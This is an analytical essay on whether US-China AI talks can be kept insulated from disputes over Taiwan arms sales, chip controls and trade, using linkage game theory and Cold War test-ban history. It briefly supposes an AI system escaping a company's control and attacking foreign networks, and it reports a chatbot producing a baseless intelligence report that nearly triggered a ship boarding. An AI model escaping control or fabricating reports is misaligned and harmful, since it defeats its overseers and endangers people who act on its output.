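# Whether AI talks between rival states can be kept apart from their other disputes

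## What AI talks between rivals are and what insulating them means

Rival governments sometimes hold official talks about a danger they share, as they did about nuclear weapons during the Cold War. In the 2020s the United States and China began such talks on artificial intelligence (AI), covering accidents, misuse by criminals and terrorists, and the use of AI in war. The two states also have many other disputes, and either can stay away from the AI talks to punish the other over one of them. How well the talks can withstand this matters because a line for warning the other side of an AI accident is most useful when relations are at their worst.

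By December 2026 Washington and Beijing had agreed on the outline of AI talks, while their main disputes remained open. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September, they agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). When Xi and President Donald Trump met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, and a decision on a tariff truce was put off until another summit in mid-December. A US arms package for Taiwan was also pending. Congress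 informally cleared the package, worth about $14 billion, in January, but by early November the White House had still not sent the formal notice that must follow, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan*.

### What the talks could cover

The leaders have gone furthest on human control of weapons, at least in words. In Bessent's account of their understanding, neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. "Involved" could mean that an officer chooses the target, or that an officer has thirty seconds to approve a target that a machine has chosen. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

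A second possible subject is notice of accidents. An incident channel is a standing line through which one government can quickly tell another about an AI accident or attack. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some have likened the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. (The Trump administration prefers to call AI "super intelligence", or SI.) Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, identified the harder disagreement behind this as who decides that an incident seriously threatens national security, and whether one side can set the threshold alone.

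Governments could also discuss misuse by third parties, such as a criminal group that uses AI to attack hospitals or a terrorist who uses it to make a pathogen. Agreement ought to be easier here because the threat comes from neither state. They could also agree to limit what AI systems may do or how capable they may become, or to require that systems pass certain tests before release. The September arrangement stops well short of that. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would not bind either side, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

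All of these subjects fall under arms control in the broad sense, meaning agreed limits, rules or exchanges of information between potential enemies that are meant to reduce the risk, cost or damage of war. The term covers a telephone line as well as a ceiling on missiles. Confidence-building measures are a modest form of arms control. They are agreed practices, such as advance notice of a missile launch, that lower the risk that one side misreads the other. The incident channel would be one of these. Most of what Washington and Beijing have proposed so far is similarly modest.

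### Dialogues, negotiations and treaties

The damage an outside dispute does to talks depends on how far they have got. In a dialogue, officials exchange views and owe each other little afterwards except perhaps another meeting. The September arrangement is a dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts, which match almost word for word. Both include a promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits", but the White House promised the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese State Council "in" November. A state can cancel a dialogue over an unrelated dispute with almost no legal consequences.

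*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials argued AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Washington can gain that insight from the talks even if they produce no agreement, but this also gives the Chinese side a reason to say less.

A negotiation aims to produce a text that will bind both sides. Each side wants something from the other, so it would lose something by walking out, but it can use the threat of doing so as leverage. Once a treaty is in force, its duties continue whether or not anyone holds a meeting, and a state that wants to end it usually has to give formal notice. Suspension is a lesser step in which one side announces that it will not hold further meetings or carry out agreed duties, without formally ending them. This appeals to an angry government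 because it registers a protest and still allows the two sides to resume later.

Diplomats also sort talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 1.5 talks include both officials and private experts, and Track 2 talks are between private experts alone. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman drew on seven years in a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. Counted back from 2026, those seven years include a trade war, a pandemic and several rounds of chip controls. But private experts cannot commit a government, and a government gives up very little by letting them talk. The survival of Track 2 talks is therefore weak evidence that Track 1 talks would survive too, because a meeting between officials is itself a political act.

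No comparable official two-party dialogue on AI appears to exist between the United States and Russia, or between other pairs of rivals, so the American-Chinese talks are the only case to study.

### Insulation and linkage

Talks or duties on one subject are insulated if they continue while a dispute on another subject gets worse, without either side giving way on that dispute to save them. Talks that continue when the other dispute is quiet, or because one side backed down, do not show insulation.

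The opposite of insulation is linkage, which means making progress or participation on one subject depend on conduct in another. Theories of bargaining try to explain why states link subjects or refuse to. Linkage requires a decision, so two subjects can share an agenda for years before anyone makes one depend on the other.

Asked about the human-control understanding after Shenzhen, Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect it, in effect claiming that it is insulated. The way the two governments have set up the talks makes that claim harder to believe. China's commerce ministry announced that the first AI dialogue took place under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, during the eighth round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). If Beijing or Washington broke off those consultations, over tariffs for example, the AI dialogue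 would lose its venue even if neither government had a complaint about AI.

Beijing, through its foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, has also presented the talks as one way of building a relationship of "constructive strategic stability" with the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). A government that sees the talks as part of the wider relationship has a reason to stop them when that relationship sours. None of this amounts to linkage yet, and there are signs of an effort to keep some issues separate. According to Huxiu, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls on chips (the rules that forbid or license their sale abroad) were not on the agenda.

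### Three tests

Suppose that in early 2027 the White House notifies Congress of the Taiwan arms package, and Beijing is furious. Three tests, each stricter than the last, would help show whether the AI talks are insulated.

The weakest test is whether meetings still take place. It is easy to pass, because delegations can attend, read out prepared statements and leave. Failing it is informative, though, because a government that refuses even to meet is sending a clear signal.

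A more demanding test is whether the two sides still carry out agreed duties. If an AI system escaped an American company's control during the quarrel and started breaking into Chinese networks, Washington would pass the test by using the incident channel. That would mean admitting a failure and giving information to a government that was denouncing it. Nobody could apply this test properly at present, because the two sides have not agreed on a threshold for giving notice. If Washington stayed silent, an outsider could not tell whether it had broken a promise or judged the incident too small to report.

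The strongest test of insulation is whether the two sides still reach new agreements. Leaders have to want an agreement enough to be seen making it with an adversary during a dispute, and to defend it at home.

This ranking reflects how politically difficult each test is to pass, but a state can fail the weakest test and still pass a stronger one. It might, for example, refuse to send a delegation but keep answering the incident channel. The difficulty also depends on the content of a commitment, so agreeing to a vague new statement can be easier than continuing to carry out an awkward old duty.

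The events of 2026 partly show how the tests work. In the weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Washington sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite imagery that had helped Iran strike American forces, as well as refineries that bought Iranian oil. A White House memo also accused Chinese entities of stealing frontier AI on an industrial scale. Two days before Trump landed, prosecutors unsealed charges accusing a Californian mayor of acting as an illegal agent of China, as Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported. The summit still went ahead and the two sides agreed to start a new round of AI talks, which passes the meetings test. It is less clear that the summit went ahead because of AI, since the leaders also had trade and much else to discuss.

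Shenzhen seems to pass the strongest test, because the human-control understanding came three days after the new chip restrictions. But the evidence is weak, because the understanding has no published details on how it works, and the chip dispute may have hurt Beijing less than it seems. Bessent said that China had placed few orders even for the chips it could still buy under licence, though he had an interest in saying so.

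### Talks that a concession has saved

Talks can also survive because one side held back from an act the other objected to. Such talks are preserved by concession and do not count as insulated, even if they look healthy from outside. Insulated talks would continue if the act went ahead, but these might not, and the side that made the concession has to keep making it.

The Taiwan arms package shows how hard it can be to separate AI talks from other disputes. WPLG's *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with China's Xi Jinping as summit begins* (2026) reported from the September summit that Xi wanted the United States to stop selling arms to Taiwan. Analysts in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) thought Washington might delay the sales because the leaders were due to meet twice more that year. The German Marshall Fund counted the current hold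 as the fourth major disruption to such sales in 21 years, and found that American worries about cooperation with Beijing had often been behind the delays. It also warned that the longer the hold lasts, the angrier Beijing will be when it ends.

Neither source connects the hold to the AI talks, so they don't show that Washington withheld the arms to save the talks. The sale of this package has not gone ahead, so nobody knows whether the new AI dialogue would survive it. The chip dispute has tested the talks to some extent, but so far the dispute over Taiwan has hardly tested them at all.

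### Why the record is hard to read

There is only one case of AI talks to study, and it is recent, so most of the evidence has to come from older negotiations on other subjects. That record is misleading in several ways.

Historians can count the negotiations that a crisis interrupted, but talks that never began because officials shelved a proposal at a bad time leave little trace. Many of these missing cases are failures of insulation, so leaving them out makes talks look sturdier than they are. Gaps between rounds cause the same problem. The American-Chinese AI dialogue began under President Joe Biden and needed renewing in 2026, but governments don't issue a communiqué to explain a lapse like that. The cause may have been a dispute, a change of president, or a lack of interest.

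Governments' public reasons may also not be their real ones. The Trump administration says its hold on arms sales to Taiwan is due to the need for munitions in the Iran war. Many observers suspect that it wants to accommodate Xi or keep a bargaining chip, and Trump has called the arms sales a "very good negotiating chip". All of these reasons could be true. Similarly, a state that leaves talks and blames an outside dispute may have already been tired of the negotiation and used the dispute as an excuse.

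Liu's *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* compares the official accounts of the May summit and finds that both governments claimed stability but meant different things by it. Even a joint success can therefore leave two incompatible descriptions of what was agreed. If the governments disagree about what they promised, they will also disagree about who broke the promise, and historians will later find documents to support either side.

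The most awkward problem is that a crisis can make leaders want talks. A near-disaster sours relations, but it also frightens leaders into wanting a hotline. It would be wrong to count the resulting talks as having survived the crisis, because the crisis caused them.

Huxiu offers a possible example, though the evidence is thin. According to its retelling of a CNN report of 18 September 2026, an American special-operations analyst used an AI chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. Two days after CNN published, American and Chinese negotiators met in New York, and by 26 September the two governments had announced the incident channel. Huxiu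 suggests that the near-boarding and the channel are connected, but acknowledges that neither government has linked them.

CNN's report cannot have started the AI talks between Washington and Beijing. The two governments had agreed in May to hold a new round, and on 17 September, the day before the report, ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) mentioned reported preparations for it. The incident itself might have started the talks if both governments knew of it in the spring, but the Pentagon declined to comment and the Chinese foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Alternatively, the talks may have been coming anyway, and the scare added the incident channel to them.

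Archives and memoirs can sometimes settle questions like these for Cold War cases, because they show what leaders told their advisers while telling the public something else. The AI talks have no such archive yet. The evidence is limited to a handful of official statements, some leaks, and remarks by officials who want the talks to look like a success.

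## Why states link talks to other disputes or keep them apart

Because there is so little evidence on the AI talks themselves, judgments about them depend a good deal on how rivals can be expected to behave in general. Strategists and economists have studied this question since about 1960 and do not agree.

### Cooperation between enemies

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin treated arms control as cooperation between potential enemies over their own armed forces. Enemies can cooperate because one side's loss in war is not always the other's gain. If a faulty radar starts a nuclear exchange that nobody wanted, both lose. *The Future of Arms Control*, a paper from the same year, used game theory to make the same point, describing military preparations, and even war, as "nonzero-sum" activities, in which both sides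 can end up better or worse off together.

This made arms control a branch of defence policy. A general could want a stronger army and also want the enemy's officers to be calm, well informed and in no hurry to fire. Schelling had already argued that measures against surprise attack fit well with a national military policy, since a government may improve its own forces while working with its enemies to make both sides' forces less dangerous.

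By this argument, a shared danger gives talks some protection from other disputes, because the danger remains when the two sides quarrel about something else. It may even grow, because officials who expect an attack are more likely to mistake an accident for one. A government that cut off an incident channel to make a point about Taiwan would therefore make itself less safe.

Schelling and Halperin's argument that both sides gain from talks explains why enemies would want them, but not why neither side would threaten to stop. The two sides may not gain equally, and one may be able to use the other's gain against it. *The Future of Arms Control* conceded that this relation to potential enemies was "still only dimly understood".

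### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control has never worked because it never can. His "Arms Control Paradox" is that the more strongly states want to fight each other, the less interest they have in agreeing to restraints. Bauer, in *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms*, summarizes the paradox by calling arms control "impossible when needed and not necessary when possible". For example, Britain and France could agree never to aim missiles at each other, but the agreement wouldn't make anyone safer.

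If Gray is right, a dispute over Taiwan and the AI talks both depend on how hostile the two states are, so it is a mistake to ask whether one will spread to the other as if they were separate. When hostility rises, the dispute gets worse and the talks lose their purpose, which has already happened by the time either side suspends them. On this view, any talks that continue must be too trivial for either side to bother stopping. That is uncomfortable, because most of the American-Chinese proposals are modest.

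Gray's successors have continued his argument. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, blames a "culturally egotistical" American habit of assuming that opponents share America's goals. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, draws on Gray to argue that Washington puts such a high priority on protecting the arms-control process that it is slow to act on violations and goes on observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Talks might then survive every outside dispute because one side has stopped looking closely at what the other is doing, and such talks would be worth very little even though they passed the meetings test.

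One good reply to Gray is that his paradox is very hard to test, because a believer can dismiss any agreement that rivals sign as unnecessary unless somebody measured the need for it beforehand. Another is that "wanting to fight" is too broad. Beijing may be willing to fight for Taiwan but have no wish to fight because an AI system misread a cargo manifest.

Gray and Schelling disagree about how wars start. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argues that if the aim is to make war less likely, a theory of arms control has to rest on a theory of the causes of war. Notice of accidents won't prevent a war that a government has decided to start, but if accidents and misreadings cause some wars, even states that are preparing to fight have something to discuss. If both kinds of war are possible, as they presumably are, the paradox applies most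 strongly to limits on what each side may build and least to measures like an incident channel. Bauer similarly defends arms control as arguably still useful, partly because its uses have widened to include exchanges of information and confidence-building measures. An admirer of Gray could answer that this defence gives up on limiting weapons and keeps only the procedural measures.

### Adding an issue to the bargain

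Around 1980, linkage theorists considered why a government would threaten talks it wants, a question that neither side of that argument answers.

Tollison and Willett (1979) observed in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* that most of the well-known proposals for linkage came from states that were strong in one area and wanted to use that strength in others. Richard Nixon's administration, which also made linkage a policy towards the Soviet Union, got Japan to accept an unwelcome deal on textiles by linking it to the return of Okinawa, which the United States still occupied. But a government may also decide not to link issues when it could. The Nixon administration refused to use linkage against Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, although their textiles posed a similar threat and it had similar leverage over them.

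Tollison and Willett themselves proposed a friendlier reason for linkage, which is that two states can sometimes strike a bargain across two issues when neither issue alone would support one. Suppose Chinese notice of AI accidents would benefit Washington by 5 and harm Beijing by 2, while extra chip licences would benefit Beijing by 4 and harm Washington by 3. Neither government would make its concession for nothing, but if they trade, each gains 2 overall. Greer's assurance that export controls are off the agenda rules out such a deal, which is one disadvantage of keeping the subjects apart.

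Adding an issue can also prevent a deal. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, worked through cases in which adding or removing an issue creates a zone of possible agreement (the range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal), shrinks or destroys that zone, or gives more to the stronger side. In the example above, Beijing could also insist on an end to arms sales to Taiwan. If Washington would lose more than 2 by agreeing, the trade fails, and the two sides would have to drop Taiwan from the talks again to revive it.

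Bigger packages are also slower and more expensive to negotiate. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) notes that Tollison and Willett and Sebenius all stressed both problems, and *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues* (Conconi, 2018) uses them to explain why linkage is not very common. The political scientist James Morrow raises another objection, summarised in *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast, 2013), that the other side may read an offer to link as a sign of weakness and hold out for more. This matters most in a crisis, when such an offer would be most useful.

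Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, considered linkage by threat as well as by trade, using games in which each of two states has two choices. In mutual linkage, both states accept conditions because they would both do worse by acting independently. In threat-induced linkage, which draws on earlier work on blackmail, one state presses the other by threatening something on a different issue. Stein also noted that it matters whether the threatened act can be undone. Unlike the killing of a hostage, a suspension of talks can be reversed. This makes a suspension easier to carry out, and so easier to believe as a threat, but it also makes the threat less frightening.

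Sebenius made the fair complaint that games with two players and two choices leave a lot out. Besides attending or walking out, an angry government can send a junior official, postpone a round by a month, or turn up and refuse to discuss anything.

### Pooled enforcement

No court or police force can make a great power keep its word, so an agreement between great powers lasts only as long as each finds it worth keeping. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, studied the same problem among firms that compete in several markets and want to keep prices high. Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, applied their reasoning to governments.

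Take one issue first. Let v be what a government gets each year from cooperating, and g what it would gain, once, by cheating. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it gives to next year compared with this year. A government that cheats collects g now. The other side then stops cooperating for good, so the cheat loses v next year, v the year after, and so on. Those losses, discounted, are dv + d²v + d³v and so on for ever, which adds up to dv/(1 − d). Cooperation therefore lasts if

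dv/(1 − d) ≥ g.

With d = 0.5 the left side is just v, so it is enough to compare v with g.

Suppose a government that cheats on the AI talks gains g = 5 and loses v = 3. The talks fail on their own because the gain exceeds the loss. The same two governments also have a trade truce, which holds because cheating on it gains only g = 3 and loses v = 6. If they link the two, so that cheating on either ends both, a government that cheats on one may as well cheat on the other, since it will lose both anyway. It would gain 5 + 3 = 8 and lose 3 + 6 = 9, so it keeps its word on both. Spagnolo calls the truce's contribution "slack enforcing power", the amount by which the penalty for cheating exceeds the temptation.

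The link that helps the weak talks makes the truce more fragile. The truce alone would survive a fall in its yearly value from 6 to 3, but when tied to the talks it fails at anything below 5. Conconi reports a similar result from the economist Nuno Limão, who modelled trade and environmental agreements. He found that if governments value the two issues independently, linking them strengthens cooperation on one and weakens it on the other.

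Tying can also do harm. Suppose this time that the AI talks, with v = 4 and g = 3, and the truce, with v = 8 and g = 6, would each last alone. They are also safe when tied together, since a state that cheats on both gains 9 but loses 12. Then the truce's v drops to 2, perhaps because companies have moved their supply chains elsewhere. A state that cheats on both still gains 9 but now loses only 6, so both the truce and the talks collapse, even though neither state has any complaint about AI. If the two had been separate, the truce would have failed but the talks would have continued, because their v of 4 still exceeds their g of 3.

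Once the truce has collapsed, the two governments might separate the talks from it, since both would be better off. The model assumes that they carry out the full punishment anyway. But if everyone expects the talks to be spared, the threat to end them no longer deters anyone from breaking the truce, and the link can no longer support weak talks as it did in the first example.

Linking two issues gains nothing if the two governments are alike, the two issues are alike, and neither issue affects the value of the other. Bernheim and Whinston proved this "irrelevance result", and Conconi restates it for governments. Under these conditions, linking raises the temptation to cheat and the penalty for cheating in equal proportion. Two copies of the weak talks, for instance, offer a gain of 10 from cheating against a loss of 6, which is no better than 5 against 3.

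The argument so far assumes that each side can see exactly what the other has done. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) drops that assumption. In its example, two firms share two markets, each with a one-in-four chance of a sales slump. A firm can't tell a slump from secret price-cutting by its rival, so it retaliates when sales fall.

| | Cooperation survives in both | In one only | In neither |
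|---|---|---|---|
| Markets kept separate | 9/16 | 6/16 | 1/16 |
| Markets linked | 9/16 | 0 | 7/16 |

Linking removes the middle column and raises each market's chance of a breakdown from 4 in 16 to 7 in 16, although nobody has cheated. Thomas admitted that these strategies were too simple. In the fuller model, linking can raise profits in some conditions, but frequent shocks in one market can destabilise another that was steady on its own. Rival governments are at least as likely as rival firms to mistake a chance setback for cheating.

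In Vaaßen's model of international agreements, shocks that hit two issues at once make states less likely to link those issues. This may help explain why governments so often "ringfence" one subject from another. A Taiwan crisis would be such a shock, since it would hit trade, chips and AI together.

In most versions of Spagnolo's model, by contrast, the best arrangement is one "grand international agreement" covering everything, because spare enforcement power can then be used wherever it is needed. Spagnolo recognised that governments seem to believe the opposite, and even have separate agreements on ozone-damaging chemicals and on whales. Perhaps they are wasting a lot of enforcement power. But the model assumes complete information and leaves out the costs of negotiating and running a large package, and Thomas's shocks suggest that these are serious omissions. Governments are probably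 right to keep agreements separate, at least where relations are as changeable as those between Washington and Beijing.

Some theorists have found conditions in which keeping issues separate works better. Spagnolo makes an exception for issues where a government gains more from cheating if it cheats on both at once. Giving each issue to an independent agency may then work better than linking them, because the agencies can't coordinate their cheating. Lohmann (1997), in *Linkage Politics*, modelled governments that bargain at home and abroad at the same time. If the punishments are linked, a breakdown in domestic politics can end cooperation with a foreign state, and vice versa. Lohmann also identified conditions in which governments do better to remove that link. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001), which models trade and cross-border pollution, reports that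 a rule forcing agreements to cover several subjects helps in some cases, makes no difference in others and sometimes does harm.

### Talks as a hostage

Pooled enforcement addresses cheating on agreements, but an arms sale to Taiwan needn't break any promise made in the AI talks or a trade truce. Beijing objects to the sale itself and might use the AI talks to try to prevent it.

A small game shows when that would work. State A is considering an arms sale worth 6 to it. State B announces that it will suspend the talks for two years if the sale goes ahead. Each year of suspension lowers A's payoff by a and B's by b. B also gains 3 from punishing A, through approval at home or a reputation for carrying out its threats.

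Solving the game starts with the last move. Once A has made the sale, B compares the 3 it would gain from punishing with the 2b it would lose. A can work this out in advance, and if it expects B to go through with the suspension, it compares the 6 it gets from the sale with the 2a it would lose.

| a | b | Will B suspend? | Will A sell? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Yes (gains 3, loses 2) | Yes (gains 6, loses 4) | The sale goes ahead and the talks stop |
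| 4 | 1 | Yes (gains 3, loses 2) | No (would gain 6, lose 8) | A drops the sale and the talks go on |
| 2 | 4 | No (would gain 3, lose 8) | Yes (gains 6, loses nothing) | The sale goes ahead and the talks go on |

The talks in the bottom row are insulated because B's threat is empty. Carrying it out would hurt B more than it would gain. The talks in the middle row continue because of a concession, and since neither a sale nor a suspension takes place, historians have no event to record.

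The top two rows differ only in how much A values the talks. Doubling that value saved the talks, but only because A gave up its sale. Talks are protected when the side making the threat values them. If only the other side does, threatening to end them gives more leverage. If both sides stand to lose 4 a year, the threat is empty again, however much A cares. Schelling compared a standoff between two nuclear forces to an exchange of hostages, in which each side has something to lose.

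The insight into China's AI that Chow's former officials valued may be an excellent reason for Washington to attend the talks, but it doesn't stop Beijing from suspending them over Taiwan. If the American government stresses this benefit too loudly, it shows Beijing how much Washington would lose from a suspension. What matters is how much the side threatening to leave would lose. That side would be Beijing in a dispute over arms sales, and Washington if it threatened to walk out over the theft of AI models, for example.

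Real governments don't have numbers as exact as those in the table. Neither side knows what the other would lose, and B has good reason to pretend that a suspension would be painless. If both would lose 4 a year but A believes that B would lose only 1, A will drop its sale because of a bluff. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) recounts a basic result from the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel that messages that require no sacrifice from the sender can be more precise when the two sides' interests are closer. A and B have directly opposed interests on the question of how much B needs the talks, so B's statements about it should count for little. What B has given up to get or keep the talks is better evidence.

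B can also change the game by shortening the suspension or by threatening it in public. In the bottom row, the talks are worth 4 a year to B, so it would lose 8 from a two-year suspension but only 2 from a six-month one. If the shorter suspension pleases people at home just as much, B still gains 3 and will go ahead. B could instead make its threat in public, so that backing down becomes humiliating. If that raises what B gains by punishing from 3 to 9, it will suspend the talks for the full two years.

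### Linkage in European alliance talks, 1860 to 1945

Few studies have tested these theories against large numbers of cases, and the best known looks at offers rather than threats. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) examined whether European states negotiating military alliances between 1860 and 1945 were more likely to reach agreement if one of them also offered trade cooperation.

To test whether a trade offer helps, Poast needed to include negotiations that failed, but these were hard to find because existing data covered alliances that states had signed. Poast therefore searched diplomatic histories for failed talks. In 1877, for example, the British prime minister, Lord Beaconsfield, wanted an alliance with Austria-Hungary against Russia and asked how much money it would take, but the two states did not form one. Poast then used matching, which pairs each negotiation that included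 a trade offer with a similar one that did not, and compared the results. In a companion analysis of earlier decades, Poast matched negotiations on factors such as army size, whether the states were neighbours, how many states took part and whether there was a crisis at the time.

In alliance negotiations from 1860 to 1945, a trade offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points, but this estimate is based on very few offers. Poast's full dataset covers 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945, of which 181 ended in an alliance. Only 20 of the 308 involved an economic offer, 12 of trade and 8 of aid. Historians may also have left some unsuccessful offers unrecorded. When Poast allowed for that, the effect could be at most 23 points.

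Between 1815 and 1859, by contrast, trade offers lowered the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points, though Poast warned that the sample was small. One proposed explanation is that European governments didn't much value free-trade agreements until Britain and France signed one in 1860. That fits the theory well enough, since a state can't win agreement by offering something the other side doesn't want, but a larger sample would make it easier to trust.

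Governments don't make trade offers at random, and they may save them for negotiations that are already going well. Matching accounts only for measured differences. According to reviewers at ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Poast's later book explains the success of alliance talks by whether the parties' war plans are compatible and whether they have attractive alternatives. If states with compatible war plans were also more willing to offer trade, some of those 36 points are due to the war plans.

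Poast's *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (2013) is another test of whether linkage makes states keep their promises. It looks at the alliances of buffer states, which are countries that lie between two rivals that are at war or have recently fought. Other states are reluctant to commit to defending such countries, so these alliances are a hard case. According to *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, Poast's doctoral dissertation, buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions avoided invasion and occupation more often than those in other arrangements. Third parties attacked them less, and their own allies took advantage of them less often. Pooled enforcement would predict this, because an ally that deserts a buffer state loses the trade as well. But allies may add trade provisions mainly to pacts they already intend to keep.

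Poast reviews other quantitative studies and finds similar results with similar weaknesses. Leeds and Savun (2007) found that linkage was associated with a lower risk of states violating alliance treaties, but linkage was not their main subject and they did not test whether it caused the lower risk. Davis (2004) found that more linkage was associated with more liberalisation in farm trade, but inferred the linkage from the institutions in which the bargaining took place. Hafner-Burton (2005) found that trade agreements with explicit human rights conditions led governments to respect those rights more, but this concerns how a state treats its own people, not how states cooperate.

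The alliance studies cover states that were trying to become allies, and benefits that one of them added to the bargain. A Chinese suspension of talks over arms for Taiwan would be a penalty imposed on a rival. The 36-point finding, which comes from the era of Bismarck to Hitler, is almost no guide to how often governments carry out such threats.

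## When leaders want the agreement: Soviet-American talks, 1958 to 1972

A threat to suspend talks should be empty when the side making it would lose too much by carrying it out. Soviet and American leaders had several chances to carry out such threats between 1958 and 1972. Their governments have since released many letters, minutes and tapes that give some idea of what each leader expected to lose. The rule mostly holds, though 1968 is a hard case for it.

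### Two conferences after the U-2 affair

On 31 October 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in Geneva, and all three soon stopped testing while they talked. The main difficulty was checking that each country complied. Seismographs pick up earthquakes as well as underground explosions, and Washington wanted to send inspectors when it couldn't tell which was which. By the spring of 1960, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the negotiators had the outline of a treaty. It would ban all tests except small underground ones, which the three powers would suspend for a limited time. The leaders still had to settle how many inspections each country would accept and how long the pause in small tests would last. They were due to meet in Paris that May.

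On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory. *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting* reports that the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, called the flight an "aggressive provocation aimed at wrecking the summit conference". In Paris he demanded that President Dwight Eisenhower condemn the flights and punish those responsible. Eisenhower refused, and the summit collapsed on 16 May before the leaders could discuss the test ban.

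The Geneva conference carried on through the collapse, and seismologists from the three countries kept meeting to plan research on detecting underground tests. On 27 May the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, announced that his country saw no need for such research on its own territory. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records Secretary of State Christian Herter's regret that Moscow had disowned its own scientists. In 68 meetings between late May and early December, the diplomats agreed on little beyond how to define a seismic magnitude and an annex on privileges and immunities. The following April the American delegation cabled that the Soviets were "not budging in even the most minute particular", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the telegram.

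So the meetings continued but produced no new agreement. The three powers also carried out their existing duties for more than a year, since none of them resumed nuclear testing until September 1961.

The Ten-Nation Disarmament Committee was also meeting in Geneva. Five Western and five Soviet-bloc states had been discussing general and complete disarmament there since March, but the committee broke up on 27 June when the Soviet-bloc delegations walked out. The Americans had just told their Soviet counterpart to expect a new proposal within days. The State Department's *Official Report of the U.S. Delegation* describes how the Polish chairman called only on communist speakers and then tried to declare the conference over. The British delegate had to take the chair.

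The same crisis hit both conferences, so the explanation for their different outcomes must lie in what each side was getting from them. The Ten-Nation talks were already stuck before the U-2 came down in May. The delegation admitted in its report that by early April neither side was ready to change its basic position. In *Letter From the Chairman of the U.S. Delegation*, Eaton (1960), the chief American delegate, told Herter that the two sides had never reached businesslike negotiation. The Americans had spent much of their effort bargaining with their own allies, especially France, and Eaton thought the Soviets had brought an all-or-nothing plan for its propaganda value. A delegation seeking propaganda can make its speeches elsewhere, and Herter expected Moscow to take its case to the UN General Assembly that autumn, which it did.

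Moscow had more to lose by leaving the test-ban talks, because the halt in American testing depended on them. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the National Security Council meeting of 24 May, eight days after the summit collapsed, John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, complained that prolonging the talks kept the United States "in a straitjacket". Herter agreed that they could not go on indefinitely, since Moscow was getting a halt in testing and giving nothing in return. Eisenhower kept American delegates at both conferences anyway. He wanted the Soviets to be responsible if the talks proved futile.

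These officials were guessing at Soviet motives, and Moscow may also have been stalling while it prepared new tests. In either case, a government can have a strong interest in continuing talks but little interest in finishing them. This seems to have protected the Geneva conference in 1960.

### Berlin, Cuba and the treaty of 1963

The halt in testing ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed tests during a crisis over West Berlin. Burr and Montford note that the Soviet military had been pressing Khrushchev to resume, so Berlin may have been the occasion more than the cause. President John F. Kennedy resumed underground testing two weeks later and atmospheric testing the following April. The nuclear powers conducted a record 178 tests in 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

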